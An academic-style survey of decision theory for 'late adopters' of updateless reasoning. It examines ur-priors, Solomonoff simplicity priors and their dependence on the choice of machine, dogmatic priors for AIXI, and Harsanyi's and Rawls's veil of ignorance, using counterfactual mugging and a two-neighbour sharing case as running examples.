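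In Meacham's example, a subject has a credence of 0.25 in an event, conditional on a theory that gives the event a chance of 0.5. If she learns that the theory is true and conditions on it, her credence in the event is 0.25, which preserves the mistake. On a loaded reading, she corrects her ur-prior before conditioning on her evidence, and her credence is 0.5. Similarly, an agent that knew Omega's coin was fair but still set w to 0.001 would use 0.5 when it reconstructed its prior. This partly answers Maher's worry about the novelist, whose beliefs in a state of ignorance would have included a mistake he has since recognized.

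Under the loaded rule, an agent whose starting point is irrational should use the rational prior that fits that starting point best. Meacham doesn't provide a measure of fit and admits that the account is incomplete without one. Two priors may also fit equally well. On one version of the rule, the agent may then switch between them whenever it likes, so it could pay Omega under one and refuse under the other. Another version prevents the switching, but only by giving one of the priors a special status for no apparent reason.

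An ideal subject's initial credences would be free of errors. But the ideal subject is supposed to be in the agent's situation, and it isn't clear how much of that situation it shares. If the strong neighbour imagines an ideal subject who starts out knowing that it is strong, the neighbour gets a prior in which k is 1 and has no reason to share. If the ideal subject knows nothing about its own strength, the neighbour has already decided which facts to leave out, which is the decision the ideal subject was supposed to help with.

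### One rational ur-prior or many

Evidential Uniqueness is the thesis that, for any total body of evidence, exactly one state of belief is rational. It implies that only one ur-prior is rational for someone with no evidence, and that this ur-prior is the same for everyone. Meacham lists Carnap, Williamson and Hedden among those who accept the thesis. According to *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes held the similar view that probabilities are in the mind but each state of partial information has only one correct prior.

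Those who reject the thesis often point to cases where theoretical virtues conflict. In Meacham's version, two theories fit all the available evidence, but one is simpler and the other unifies more. It seems that two reasonable people could weigh simplicity and unification differently and so disagree about which theory is more likely.

Pruss (2015) suggests the intermediate position that the right priors depend on the kind of agent, perhaps with some constraints that apply to all agents. Humans would then share a standard that needn't apply to other kinds of agent.

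Uniqueness appeals to a late adopter because the adopter's own history doesn't affect which ur-prior is correct. A strong neighbour and a weak one who both reasoned correctly would arrive at the same k, however differently they had lived. The kind-relative view has the same result if both are human. But believing that there is a unique ur-prior doesn't tell anyone what it is. Meacham makes this point about the problem of finding the best fit. Calling the best fit the one rational function only asserts that an answer exists, and a defender of uniqueness still has to describe that function in detail. One proposal gives more weight to situations with shorter descriptions, although Pruss (2026) thinks the choice of language is a big problem for it.

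Schwarz, a philosopher, asks why some beliefs would be rational without evidence when others aren't. Trusting one's senses without independent evidence of their reliability seems fine, but being confident that space is curved, without evidence, does not, though that would also bring one closer to the truth. He suggests that rational priors would lead to true beliefs in other circumstances too, not just in the agent's actual ones. By that standard, the strong neighbour can't justify a high k by pointing out that it is strong, since the same k would have misled it if it had been weak. The standard only rules out some priors, though. Both 0.45 and 0.5 could meet it, and the neighbour's choice depends on which it uses.

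Meacham's averaging formula is easiest to understand if uniqueness is true. The agent is then unsure which ur-prior is the rational one, and cr(ici) is its confidence in each answer. If several ur-priors are rational, there may be no such fact to be unsure about. A neighbour who thinks 0.45 and 0.5 are equally permissible isn't 50% confident in each, just as someone who may drive or take the train isn't 50% confident that the train is correct. The neighbour could still ask which of the two was its own ur-prior, but to answer, it would again have to consult its history or its present standards. If those don't settle the question, sharing and keeping everything are both permissible, and it can do whichever it prefers.

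Meacham also sketches a version of the rule that coordinates different agents, and this one requires an objective ur-prior. A global strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and its value is

the sum over i of cr(oupi) × [the sum over j of oupi(wj : GCS) × u(wj)],

where GCS is the claim that everyone follows the global strategy and each oupi is a candidate for the objective ur-prior. Each agent then does its own part in whichever global strategy comes out best. Using an objective ur-prior saves Meacham from having to pick one agent's prior for everyone.

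This could help agents with the same values act together without communicating. It helps selfish agents less, because each agent still applies the formula with its own utilities. For the strong neighbour, the best global strategy is for the other neighbour to share whenever that neighbour is strong and for itself never to share, so it keeps everything.

### Are earlier beliefs worse beliefs?

Several people challenged Meacham to explain why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences rather than its current ones.

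Meacham replies that the complaint begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, since that rule is in dispute. If "reasonable" instead means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent that follows the theory is doing what is reasonable given its current credences, because its strategy takes them into account. If the critic is instead asking why anyone should believe the theory, Meacham answers that it deserves belief to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

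That last answer is a weaker defence of ur-priors than it looks. Eve's case is the theory's clearest success, but she knows the rules from the start and learns nothing surprising about them. Her case supports choosing whole strategies, but gives little support to choosing them by beliefs one no longer holds. The transparent boxes are a better test because the agent learns something important before acting. Under the evidential version of cohesive decision theory, the agent should take only the first box even when it can see that the box is empty. Meacham lists this among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

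*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a different justification for following an earlier plan, treating it as something like cooperating with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory proper. (LessWrong is a forum where much of the work on updateless decision theory has appeared.) This makes paying Omega look less strange to someone who made the plan before the toss. The justification is harder to apply to an ur-prior, since there may never have been a past self who held those beliefs and could benefit from the cooperation.

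The complaint also conflates two ways earlier beliefs can be worse, which are being less informed and being mistaken. Being less informed does limited harm because a policy can include instructions for what to do with new information. For example, Dai's agent does as well with the urn as one that conditions on each draw. But a policy chosen using a mistaken prior may include bad instructions for every later situation.

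Pruss raises the second possibility for priors in general. Some agents might eagerly look for patterns in a world that has none, and others might be so cautious that they miss the order in a very regular world. Their beliefs might eventually converge on the truth, but it would take longer than anyone wants to wait.

An updateless agent may not get even that slow correction. Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, expects the beliefs of ordinary agents with reasonable priors to come to agree in practice, but argues that we can't rely on this for updateless agents. An agent that is updateless in the strongest sense keeps every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible point, possibly before it existed, when it knew only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason. Any flaw in its prior then affects everything it does. If the prior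 also covers mathematics, as in the digit-of-pi version of the mugging, the agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation.

Wyeth suggests instead that an agent choose its commitments using everything it knows at the time, much like the late adopter who freezes its present beliefs. Wyeth expects this to do about as well as updatelessness, except perhaps around when the agent is created. But for a late adopter, the exception covers everything it knew before it adopted the rule.

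The case of No-mega, who pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega, shows how a mistaken prior can keep affecting an agent's choices. Suppose an agent's ur-prior assigns a probability of 1/2 to No-mega existing, high enough to make refusing Omega the better policy. The agent might later find overwhelming evidence that No-mega doesn't exist. If No-mega would have paid only agents that refuse even after they see such evidence, the ur-prior still favors refusing, so the agent refuses despite the evidence.

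Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory (UDT), has raised this worry using an imaginary world of lizards who reward agents for updating. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), Demski writes that the theory works well for problems that had a high probability in the prior but "in some senses, does not learn". The page describes a compromise in which the agent may revise its prior in some ways, such as when it thinks of a possibility it had missed, without conditioning on everything it observes. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost of UDT". Ordinary decision theories need only the agent's present beliefs, but defenders of updatelessness must still explain what the prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should contain.

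Dai doubts that this is a special problem for updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian could start out confident that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples, and avoid apples for life. A reasonable prior would solve the problem in both cases by giving such beings very little weight. Dai isn't sure that priors are merely subjective, and thinks working out what they should be is part of the project of philosophy.

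Demski agrees that ordinary agents can have bad priors, but thinks updateless ones are considerably worse off. Evidence can reduce an ordinary agent's confidence in the god, and other people can correct its expectations. For an updateless agent, only the prior weight counts. One response is that strange possibilities may offset each other. If the prior gives equal weight to No-mega and to a being who pays $10,000 to agents that would have paid Omega, the two cancel out and the agent goes back to paying. Demski accepts that some possibilities cancel but doesn't expect all of them to.

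Demski seems right that mistakes are harder for an updateless agent to escape. This makes Dai's remedy more urgent, but doesn't show that it is the wrong one. A late adopter has some advantage because it chooses its prior after having time to think. It can lower the weight on No-mega if it concludes that nobody should ever have taken such a being so seriously, but not just because it has met Omega. An agent that first doubts No-mega while Omega is standing in front of it may find it hard to tell which of these is its reason.

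## Simplicity priors and the choice of description language

An agent that doesn't trust its own judgment about beings like No-mega could use a formula to set its prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known candidate in 1964, a prior that gives more weight to whatever a short computer program can produce. Priors of this kind are called simplicity priors.

### How the Solomonoff prior works

The agent first writes each possible history as a string of 0s and 1s. It then picks a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer if it gets the right instructions. Programs for this machine are also strings of 0s and 1s. A program n bits long has a weight of 2^−n, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it. The prior weight of a history x is

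M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x.

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of a shorter one. If only two of the remaining programs print x, one 10 bits long and the other 12, then M(x) is 1/1,024 + 1/4,096, or about 0.0012. Hutter's short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes M(x) as the probability that the machine's output starts with x when its input is a series of fair coin flips.

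Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the idea with two short Python programs. One prints 0 forever. The other prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s, and it is several lines longer because it has to count the 0s. Someone who has seen ten 0s and measures length in Python will therefore expect another 0. The weights of all histories can add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, but an agent can rescale them. For a choice that depends on two histories, only the ratio of their weights matters.

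This formula should appeal to a late adopter because it has no term for who the agent is, what it has seen or what would benefit it. A strong neighbour and a weak one who use the same machine and describe the histories in the same way will calculate the same k, the prior probability of being the strong one. The formula also gives a weight to every history, including those the agent's evidence has ruled out, so it supplies what conditioning erased without requiring any record or memory of the agent's earlier beliefs.

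### One bit can reverse the choice

The weights depend on the machine, because a history that is short to describe in one programming language may be long in another. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x on machine U. For any two suitable universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

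The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. Any program for V works on U with the interpreter in front, so descriptions on U are longer than on V by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) apply this to LISP and Python, and add that the constant may be large but stops mattering once the strings are long enough.

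In counterfactual mugging, a very small constant can matter. Suppose an agent that has seen tails uses the Solomonoff prior to get w, the prior weight on heads. For simplicity, assume that each history gets nearly all its weight from one program. If the program for the heads history is d bits longer than the one for the tails history, the odds of heads are 1 to 2^d, so w = 1/(1 + 2^d).

| Extra bits for heads | w | Value of the paying policy | Choice |
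|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | +$4,950 | Pay |
| 6 | 1/65 | +$55.38 | Pay |
| 7 | 1/129 | −$21.71 | Refuse |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | −$99.99 | Refuse |

The choice changes between six and seven bits because the threshold for paying is odds of 1 to 100, and 100 lies between 2^6 and 2^7. For comparison, a character of text usually takes eight bits.

Changing the machine can easily supply the extra bit. Suppose heads needs six more bits than tails on one machine, and a second machine runs every old program with a 1 added in front. Every program is then one bit longer, so the odds stay the same. Now suppose the second machine also has one new program, which starts with 0, prints the tails history and is as long as the lengthened tails program. The tails history now has two programs of that length, so its weight relative to heads doubles. This has the same effect as a seventh bit, and the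 agent refuses to pay.

The theorem allows much larger shifts than this. One history can become c bits shorter while the other becomes c bits longer, which changes the odds by a factor of 4^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same factor as a limit on how much the rescaled weight of a hypothesis can change, and warns that such constants may be large because they grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter. The odds under two ordinary programming languages may well differ by far less than the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

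Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why the phrase "up to a constant" can mislead. The difference per bit approaches zero if we fix two machines and lengthen the string, but it can be as large as we like if we fix the string first and then choose the machines. A late adopter is in the second situation, because the two histories are already fixed and it has yet to choose a machine.

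The choice of description language makes little difference if everyone knows that the coin is fair, because most natural ways of describing a toss use one bit for either result, so w is 1/2. The choice matters more for facts that have no known chance, such as the strength of the strong neighbour, who shares only if k is below about 0.47. If the two positions take equally long to describe, k is 1/2 and the neighbour keeps everything. If being strong takes one more bit to describe, k is 1/3 and the neighbour shares.

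The digit-of-pi version of the mugging has a different problem, which is that the Solomonoff prior still reflects mathematical facts even though it leaves out what the agent has observed. A program that calculates the digit correctly will output an odd digit. To produce a history in which Omega finds an even digit, a program needs an exception for that one place, and picking out one place among a million takes about 20 bits. The stakes in this version are $1,000 against $1 million, so the threshold is odds of 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 100. The agent pays only if "even" takes at most nine extra bits, so at about 20 bits it refuses.

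### Why more data doesn't help an updateless agent

For an agent that updates, the choice of machine usually matters less as evidence comes in. Suppose two agents use different machines, and their odds on a theory against its rival differ by a factor of 128, or seven bits. If each observation is twice as likely under the theory as under the rival, seven observations bring the more doubtful agent to the odds the other started with. Neth describes a more general result, that the largest disagreement between the probabilities of two agents with different Solomonoff priors almost surely shrinks to zero as they see more of the same data.

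Even then, the choice of machine matters in the short run. Neth points out that on a "gruesome" machine, a run of 0s followed by 1s can be simpler than a run of 0s that never ends. An agent using that machine could expect a 1 after seeing ten 0s.

Data doesn't help an updateless agent in the same way when it compares policies. Dai's algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* can ignore a possible world only if the algorithm never receives its current input there and the world doesn't depend on its output. The agent never sees a tails-up coin in the heads history, but that history does depend on what the agent would do if it saw one, because Omega predicts this. So the heads history stays in the calculation with its original weight, and a w of 1/65 at the start is still 1/65 after a century of observations.

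Evidence can still settle questions that the two histories have in common. If Omega has a long public record of honesty, and the record is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, then histories that combine that record with a dishonest Omega will have little weight on almost any reasonable machine. But no amount of evidence changes the relative weight of heads and tails, which the choice depends on.

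Demski shows how much can depend on this in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. In one example, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week that the agent would have paid on tails. The expected-value calculation is the same each week, so an agent with w at 1/65 pays $5,200 a year forever, while an agent with w at 1/129 never pays.

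Demski adds that agents need broad priors to learn, but a prior as broad as Solomonoff's gives some weight to many strange worlds. Dai's remedy was to give such worlds very little weight, which the Solomonoff prior does to some extent. If No-mega, who pays agents that would have refused Omega, takes 10 more bits to describe than Omega, then refusing gains less than $10 for every $4,950 that paying gains. But a program can add six zeros to No-mega's reward for only a few bits. If this takes five bits, No-mega's weight falls by a factor of 32 while its reward grows by a factor of a million, and refusing becomes the better policy. To avoid this, the agent needs a limit on how much it can value any outcome, and the Solomonoff prior doesn't include one.

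### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can have lasting effects on an agent that acts as well as predicts, even if it updates. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments, updates it, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards are between 0 and 1.

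They construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however bad. It puts about 99% of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The other 1% or so goes to an ordinary mixture of environments. While the agent follows the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes the 99%. Departing from the policy has an expected reward below 0.01, so the agent keeps following it as long as it expects more than that from following it.

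In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward each time it predicts a bit correctly, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior follows this policy and does worse than random guessing. More generally, any computable policy, including doing nothing, is close to optimal under some universal prior. They conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

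The machine behind a dogmatic prior doesn't have to be very different from an ordinary one. By one calculation, it can imitate the ordinary machine with at most seven extra bits if the threshold for departing from the chosen policy is 0.01. The ordinary machine needs more extra bits to imitate the dogmatic one, because it needs a description of that policy.

AIXI stays dogmatic because it never tries the action that would test the threat. Extra exploration can therefore help, though Leike and Hutter note that it can also sacrifice reward or be dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, in which the agent sometimes samples a hypothesis according to its probability and acts as if it were true. A late adopter facing Omega can't solve its problem this way, because it already knows how the coin landed and no experiment it could run would show how much prior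 weight heads deserved.

### Is any machine privileged?

Some machines look obviously unnatural. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million random bits, to which an ordinary machine gives a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. He then builds a second machine that prints this string if its input starts with 0 and runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the input if it starts with 1. The second machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2.

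Müller tried to express mathematically what is wrong with the second machine. It can imitate the ordinary one by adding a single bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate it. He considered a random walk in which universal machines imitate one another, hoping that the walk would spend most of its time at natural machines. Each machine's weight would be the share of time the walk spent there. But when the walk covers all universal machines, these shares don't exist, because the walk can continue forever along a chain of machines, each of which mostly imitates a slightly modified copy of itself.

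He also gives a more general reason to expect failure. Anyone who describes the world in strings has to decide which string stands for which state of affairs, and relabelling the strings turns one universal machine into another that is just as good. In the mugging, we could swap the string for the heads history with the string for the tails history. If heads needed seven more bits than tails before the swap, it would need seven fewer afterwards. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity.

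Leike and Hutter discuss the simpler requirement that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This would exclude many odd machines, but they point out that someone still has to choose the reference machine. Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because the agent must still decide how much weight to give each machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that putting a prior over all universal machines leads to the same class of priors as choosing a single machine.

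Rathmanner and Hutter defend the Solomonoff prior in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). They say that the choice of machine matters only for short strings, and suggest putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the string to be predicted. This is sensible for a forecaster, but a late adopter can't include everything it knows, because that would include the result of the toss. It would have to decide which facts to leave out, and it wanted a formula partly to avoid that decision.

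*Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a claim as a prediction of its theory only if the claim holds for every universal machine. This rule doesn't settle whether to pay in the mugging, because w is large enough to justify paying under some machines but not others.

The most practical reply is to agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out. Everyone could still write in their favourite language and include an interpreter for it. This convention could stop two neighbours from arguing over k, and would make it harder for either to pick a machine that suits them. But it wouldn't show that the resulting k is right. If being strong happened to take one bit less to describe than being weak on the agreed machine, k would be 2/3.

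Sterkenburg doubts that the theory itself gives a reason to prefer any universal machine. Its main advantage is that a Solomonoff predictor eventually learns any computable pattern, and this is true for every universal machine. An argument for one machine would have to come from elsewhere, and would closely resemble an argument for particular assumptions about the world. He also questions how much simplicity has to do with the success of these predictors. They learn because they give every computable pattern positive weight. That is enough for a predictor with unlimited data, but an updateless agent needs to know how much weight each history gets.

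### Approximating an uncomputable prior

Even an agent that has settled on a machine can't calculate the prior exactly. To find the shortest program for a history, it would have to know whether any shorter program that is still running will ever print that history, and no general procedure can determine this. It can stop the search after a fixed time and use the shortest programs found so far, but the result may depend on when it stops. After a day, the best heads program might be nine bits longer than the best tails program, so the agent refuses. After a week, it might have found a heads program four bits shorter than the earlier one, so it pays. It can't tell whether another week would reverse the decision.

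Neth argues that approximation also undermines the claim that different machines eventually lead to the same predictions. For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence by always choosing a bit that the predictor considers no more likely than the other. The predictor never learns this sequence and gives it a probability of zero. Two approximations can fail to learn different sequences, so they may go on disagreeing however much data they share.

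Sterkenburg adds that any computable method of prediction counts as an approximation to the Solomonoff prior, given a suitable machine and cutoff. So telling an agent to approximate the prior rules out very little. The agent has to choose both the machine and the cutoff, and a late adopter chooses them already knowing which answer would cost it $100.

An approximation can also introduce new failures. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, describes a prior that prevents a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

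### The cost of locating an observer

The formula has no term for an agent's position, but the histories it weighs may have to include that position. If a history records what one agent observes, a program that prints it has to generate the world and also find the agent in it and print what that agent sees. The second step takes extra bits, and how many depends on how the language specifies an agent.

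The strong neighbour's choice depends almost entirely on these extra bits. A single world contains both neighbours, so generating it takes the same number of bits whichever of them the agent is, and only the number needed to find the agent can differ. If the language identifies people by house number, it might take the same number of bits to find either neighbour, which makes k equal to 1/2. If the language ranks people by strength, a very short phrase can pick out the strongest household in a district of thousands, while an average household needs a long number. The strong neighbour then gets a k close to 1 when it compares its position with that of a particular average household, and it has no reason to share.

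An agent can avoid this problem by weighting whole worlds instead of one person's observations within them, as Dai's original algorithm does. That works if the agent cares about what happens in the world regardless of who it is. A selfish agent still has to specify whose welfare it cares about, and if it picks the person it now knows it is, the strong neighbour keeps everything again.

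## The veil of ignorance as a prior over positions

The strong neighbour could avoid favouring itself by choosing as if it didn't know which person it was. The economist John Harsanyi proposed this standpoint in 1953, and the philosopher John Rawls later made a version of it famous as the veil of ignorance. A late adopter might hope to get k, the prior probability of being the strong one, from the veil without needing records or a choice of programming language.

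### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone choosing between capitalism and socialism. If they prefer capitalism because it makes them rich, that is a personal preference. To form a moral one, they have to ignore their own place in society and choose as if they had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of its n members. An observer who does this and maximises expected utility ranks societies by

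(u1 + u2 + ... + un)/n,

where ui is the utility of living as person i. In other words, the observer ranks them by average utility.

The observer imagines having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In Harsanyi's example, whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish depends on whether the students like fish, not on whether the observer does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call this the Principle of Acceptance and note that it is missing from the 1953 paper, appears in a footnote in 1955, and is stated precisely only in a 1977 book.

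They derive the average with an example about fruit. Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so bananas are worth 1 and coconuts 0 on each person's own scale. Suppose an apple is worth 0.8 to Ann, meaning she would swap it for an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. An observer who imagines being Ann accepts this preference. If the observer values being Ann with a banana at v and being Ann with a coconut at w, then being Ann with an apple must be worth 0.8v + 0.2w. If v is 0.9 and w is 0.1, that is 0.74. If being Bob with a strawberry is worth 0.5, an even chance of being Ann or Bob is worth 0.62.

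The averaging is just expected utility theory. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes the 1955 paper as saying that it follows "without any additional ethical postulates". That is true once the chances are equal, but the equal chances need a defence, and Harsanyi gives two. One is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when nothing favours any of them. The other is the moral principle that everyone's interests should start with the same weight. A late adopter needs to know which defence it is relying on, because evidence about how people end up in their positions could change a 1/n that comes from the principle of indifference. Under the moral principle, 1/n isn't an estimate, so that evidence is irrelevant to it.

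### Who one is and what the world is like

An agent can be ignorant of what the world is like, of who it is in that world, or of both. The prior for any situation therefore has two factors:

P(world and position) = P(world) × P(position given world).

An equal chance of being each person gives only the second factor. In counterfactual mugging, the agent is the same person whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the veil doesn't help it find w, the prior weight on heads. The same is true when a digit of pi replaces the coin.

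The case of the two neighbours can involve either kind of ignorance. The strong neighbour might imagine a different history, in which it was weak and the other was strong. It then needs a probability for that history and a value for r, the chance that the other would have shared. Or it might leave history as it is and imagine being the weak neighbour. In that case r is not a separate unknown, because the strong neighbour it would depend on is the one now choosing the policy, and will share if the policy is to share.

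The usual argument for being updateless relies on ignorance about the world. The traveller in the desert and the agent facing Omega do well because their policies benefit them in other situations they could have been in. A late adopter that wants gains like these needs a prior over histories, including ones in which it was weak. Harsanyi's veil assigns an equal chance of being each person, which suits an agent that has already decided it shouldn't matter which person it is. It provides a prior over histories only if the agent also assumes that it could just as easily have had its neighbour's place. That assumption is plausible if the two of them drew lots for the good land, and much less so if the strong one inherited it.

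### A strong position and a weak one

Suppose the strong position comes with 100 units of food and the weak one with none. In either position, x units have a utility of √x. Sharing equally gives each person 50 units.

| Policy | Utility if strong | Utility if weak | Value at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Share equally | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Sharing is better at equal odds because the strong one loses only 2.93 and the weak one gains 7.07. If the probability of being the strong one is k, keeping everything is worth 10k and sharing is worth 7.07, so sharing is better when k is below 0.707. In the earlier version of this bargain, where the strong one lost as much as the weak one gained, k had to be below about 0.47.

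But k depends on how the agent lists the positions. Suppose it lists a strong farmer, a strong miller, a strong innkeeper and a weak labourer, and gives each a probability of 1/4. Then k is 0.75 and keeping everything is worth 7.5, so the agent keeps everything, even though the food and the utilities are the same as before.

Harsanyi's rule doesn't allow this, because it counts people, not descriptions of them. If there really were three strong people with 100 units each and one weak person with none, pooling the food would give everyone 75 units. Each person would then have a utility of 8.66, compared with an average of 7.5 if the strong people kept everything. When everyone in a fixed group has the same utility function with diminishing returns, sharing the pooled food equally gives at least as high an average utility as any other division. The answer reversed at 0.75 only because the extra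 strong positions raised k without adding any food to the pool.

The agent still has to decide what counts as one position. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Rawls's parties imagine being representatives of social classes, whereas Harsanyi's observer imagines being individuals. In a district with one strong household that has 100 units of food and 49 weak ones that have none, sharing equally gives every household 2 units, with a utility of 1.41. If the strong household keeps everything, the expected utility is 0.2 with equal odds for each household, which is worse than sharing, but 5 with equal odds for each class, which is better. Rawls wouldn't use odds, but an agent that took its list of positions from Rawls and its odds from Harsanyi would keep the food.

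### When the number of people is uncertain

Counting gets harder when it isn't certain who will exist. *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) begins with a way the veil can fail. The first generation must choose whether to save for a second generation or leave no descendants. If the people choosing think their choice causes the outcome, they can reason that they exist whatever they choose, while later people will exist only if they save. So they must be the first generation, and if they are selfish they will save nothing.

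A late adopter can have the same difficulty. If someone asks the strong neighbour whether it will share, the neighbour can infer from the question that it is strong.

Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution takes away no more of the parties' knowledge, but has them treat their choice as evidence of which principles govern society, not as a cause of those principles. Choosing to save is then evidence that earlier generations saved too, and that the parties might belong to a later, richer generation.

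The veil of ignorance stops the parties from working out who they are, but they still need to assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. In one example, the first generation has a well-being of 5 if it doesn't save. If it saves, its well-being is 1, and there is a 50% chance that a second generation of the same size exists, with a well-being of 13. The value of saving depends on how the parties count the possible positions when they assign these probabilities.

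| What the parties treat as equally likely | Value of saving | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Being in either generation | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | Save |
| Each possible position: first generation with a successor, first without one, or second | (1 + 1 + 13)/3 = 5 | Indifferent |
| Each result of the chance event, and then each generation that exists | (7 + 1)/2 = 4 | Don't save |

Gustafsson and Mogensen favour the method in the last row. They show that parties using either of the others can end up, over a series of choices, with a plan that is worse for everyone however chance turns out. In one case, parties who treat the two generations as equally likely end up with a plan that gives the first generation 2 or 10, depending on chance, when another plan would have given it 3 or 11. Nobody else exists under either plan. The method they favour can, oddly, pick an option under which each generation expects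 less, given that it exists. They argue that this needn't worry parties who don't think they are equally likely to be in every generation.

The three methods agree when the same people exist whatever happens, but otherwise they can disagree about sharing. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a weak neighbour ever moves in next door. To share, the strong one must set aside 50 units of food before the toss, and this food rots if nobody comes. Sharing gives everyone who exists a utility of 7.07, while keeping everything has an expected utility of 10k, where k is the probability of being the strong one. In the order of the table, the methods set k to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so the agent shares under the first two and keeps everything under the last. The last method also suits the two-factor prior above, since it leaves the coin at even odds and only then divides the probability among people.

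### Choosing without probabilities

Rawls objects to using probabilities behind the veil when no empirical evidence supports them. His parties don't know their social position, talents or special interests, and they choose by the maximin rule, ranking policies by their worst outcomes. They therefore favour the institutions that are best for the worst-off person.

With maximin, a late adopter wouldn't need to find k. The worst outcome is 0 units if the agent keeps everything and 50 if it shares, so it shares whether k is 0.1 or 0.999. It only needs to include the weak position among those it considers. But the agent would still share if moving the food wasted so much that both neighbours ended up with 1 unit, even though at equal odds this is worth 1 and keeping everything is worth 5. Maximin is also awkward for anyone who became updateless because of cases like counterfactual mugging. The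 agent would refuse to pay, because it can lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing.

Harsanyi makes a similar complaint about using maximin in everyday life. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. Maximin forbids the Chicago job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is.

He also argues that nobody can really avoid probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses. If they choose the first, they are acting as if the candidate has at least a 50% chance of winning. Similarly, someone who follows maximin is acting as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. Anyone whose choices satisfy some basic axioms of rationality behaves as if they assigned probabilities to outcomes. So a late adopter that satisfies the axioms acts on some value of k even if it declines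 to name one, though the axioms don't favour 1/2 over any other value.

This criticism may overstate Rawls's position. Gustafsson and Mogensen describe maximin as his rule of thumb for special conditions, including that the parties care very little about anything above the minimum they can guarantee. If food beyond 50 units were worthless, for example, keeping everything would be worth 7.07k and sharing 7.07, so expected utility would favour sharing for every k below 1, as maximin does.

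Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, doubts that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree mainly about decision theory. Rawls leaves out probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi uses equal odds to represent an ideal of impersonality. If that is right, a late adopter has to know what it wants the veil to represent before choosing between the two versions.

### What the utilities measure

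Harsanyi's utilities, which economists call von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, come from choices between gambles, as Ann's 0.8 did. In the food example, a utility of √x means the agent is indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. Rawls objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these utilities measure how much people care about different outcomes, and that their willingness to take risks is only the evidence for this.

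Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that an average of these utilities might not be an average of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Harsanyi needs an extra premise linking the two. Suppose well-being is proportional to food. Then keeping everything and sharing equally both give an average of 50, so a utilitarian should be indifferent between them. The observer prefers sharing only because they are averse to risk.

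Harsanyi has had several defenders. Broome and Risse offer a reply that, Weymark (2005) grants in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, though he has normative doubts about it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend a companion theorem of Harsanyi's that doesn't use a veil. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that it can extend to gambles in a way that satisfies the theorem's conditions. Any observer who meets those conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the dispute is largely about words, because "well-being" didn't refer to any one precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to choose one.

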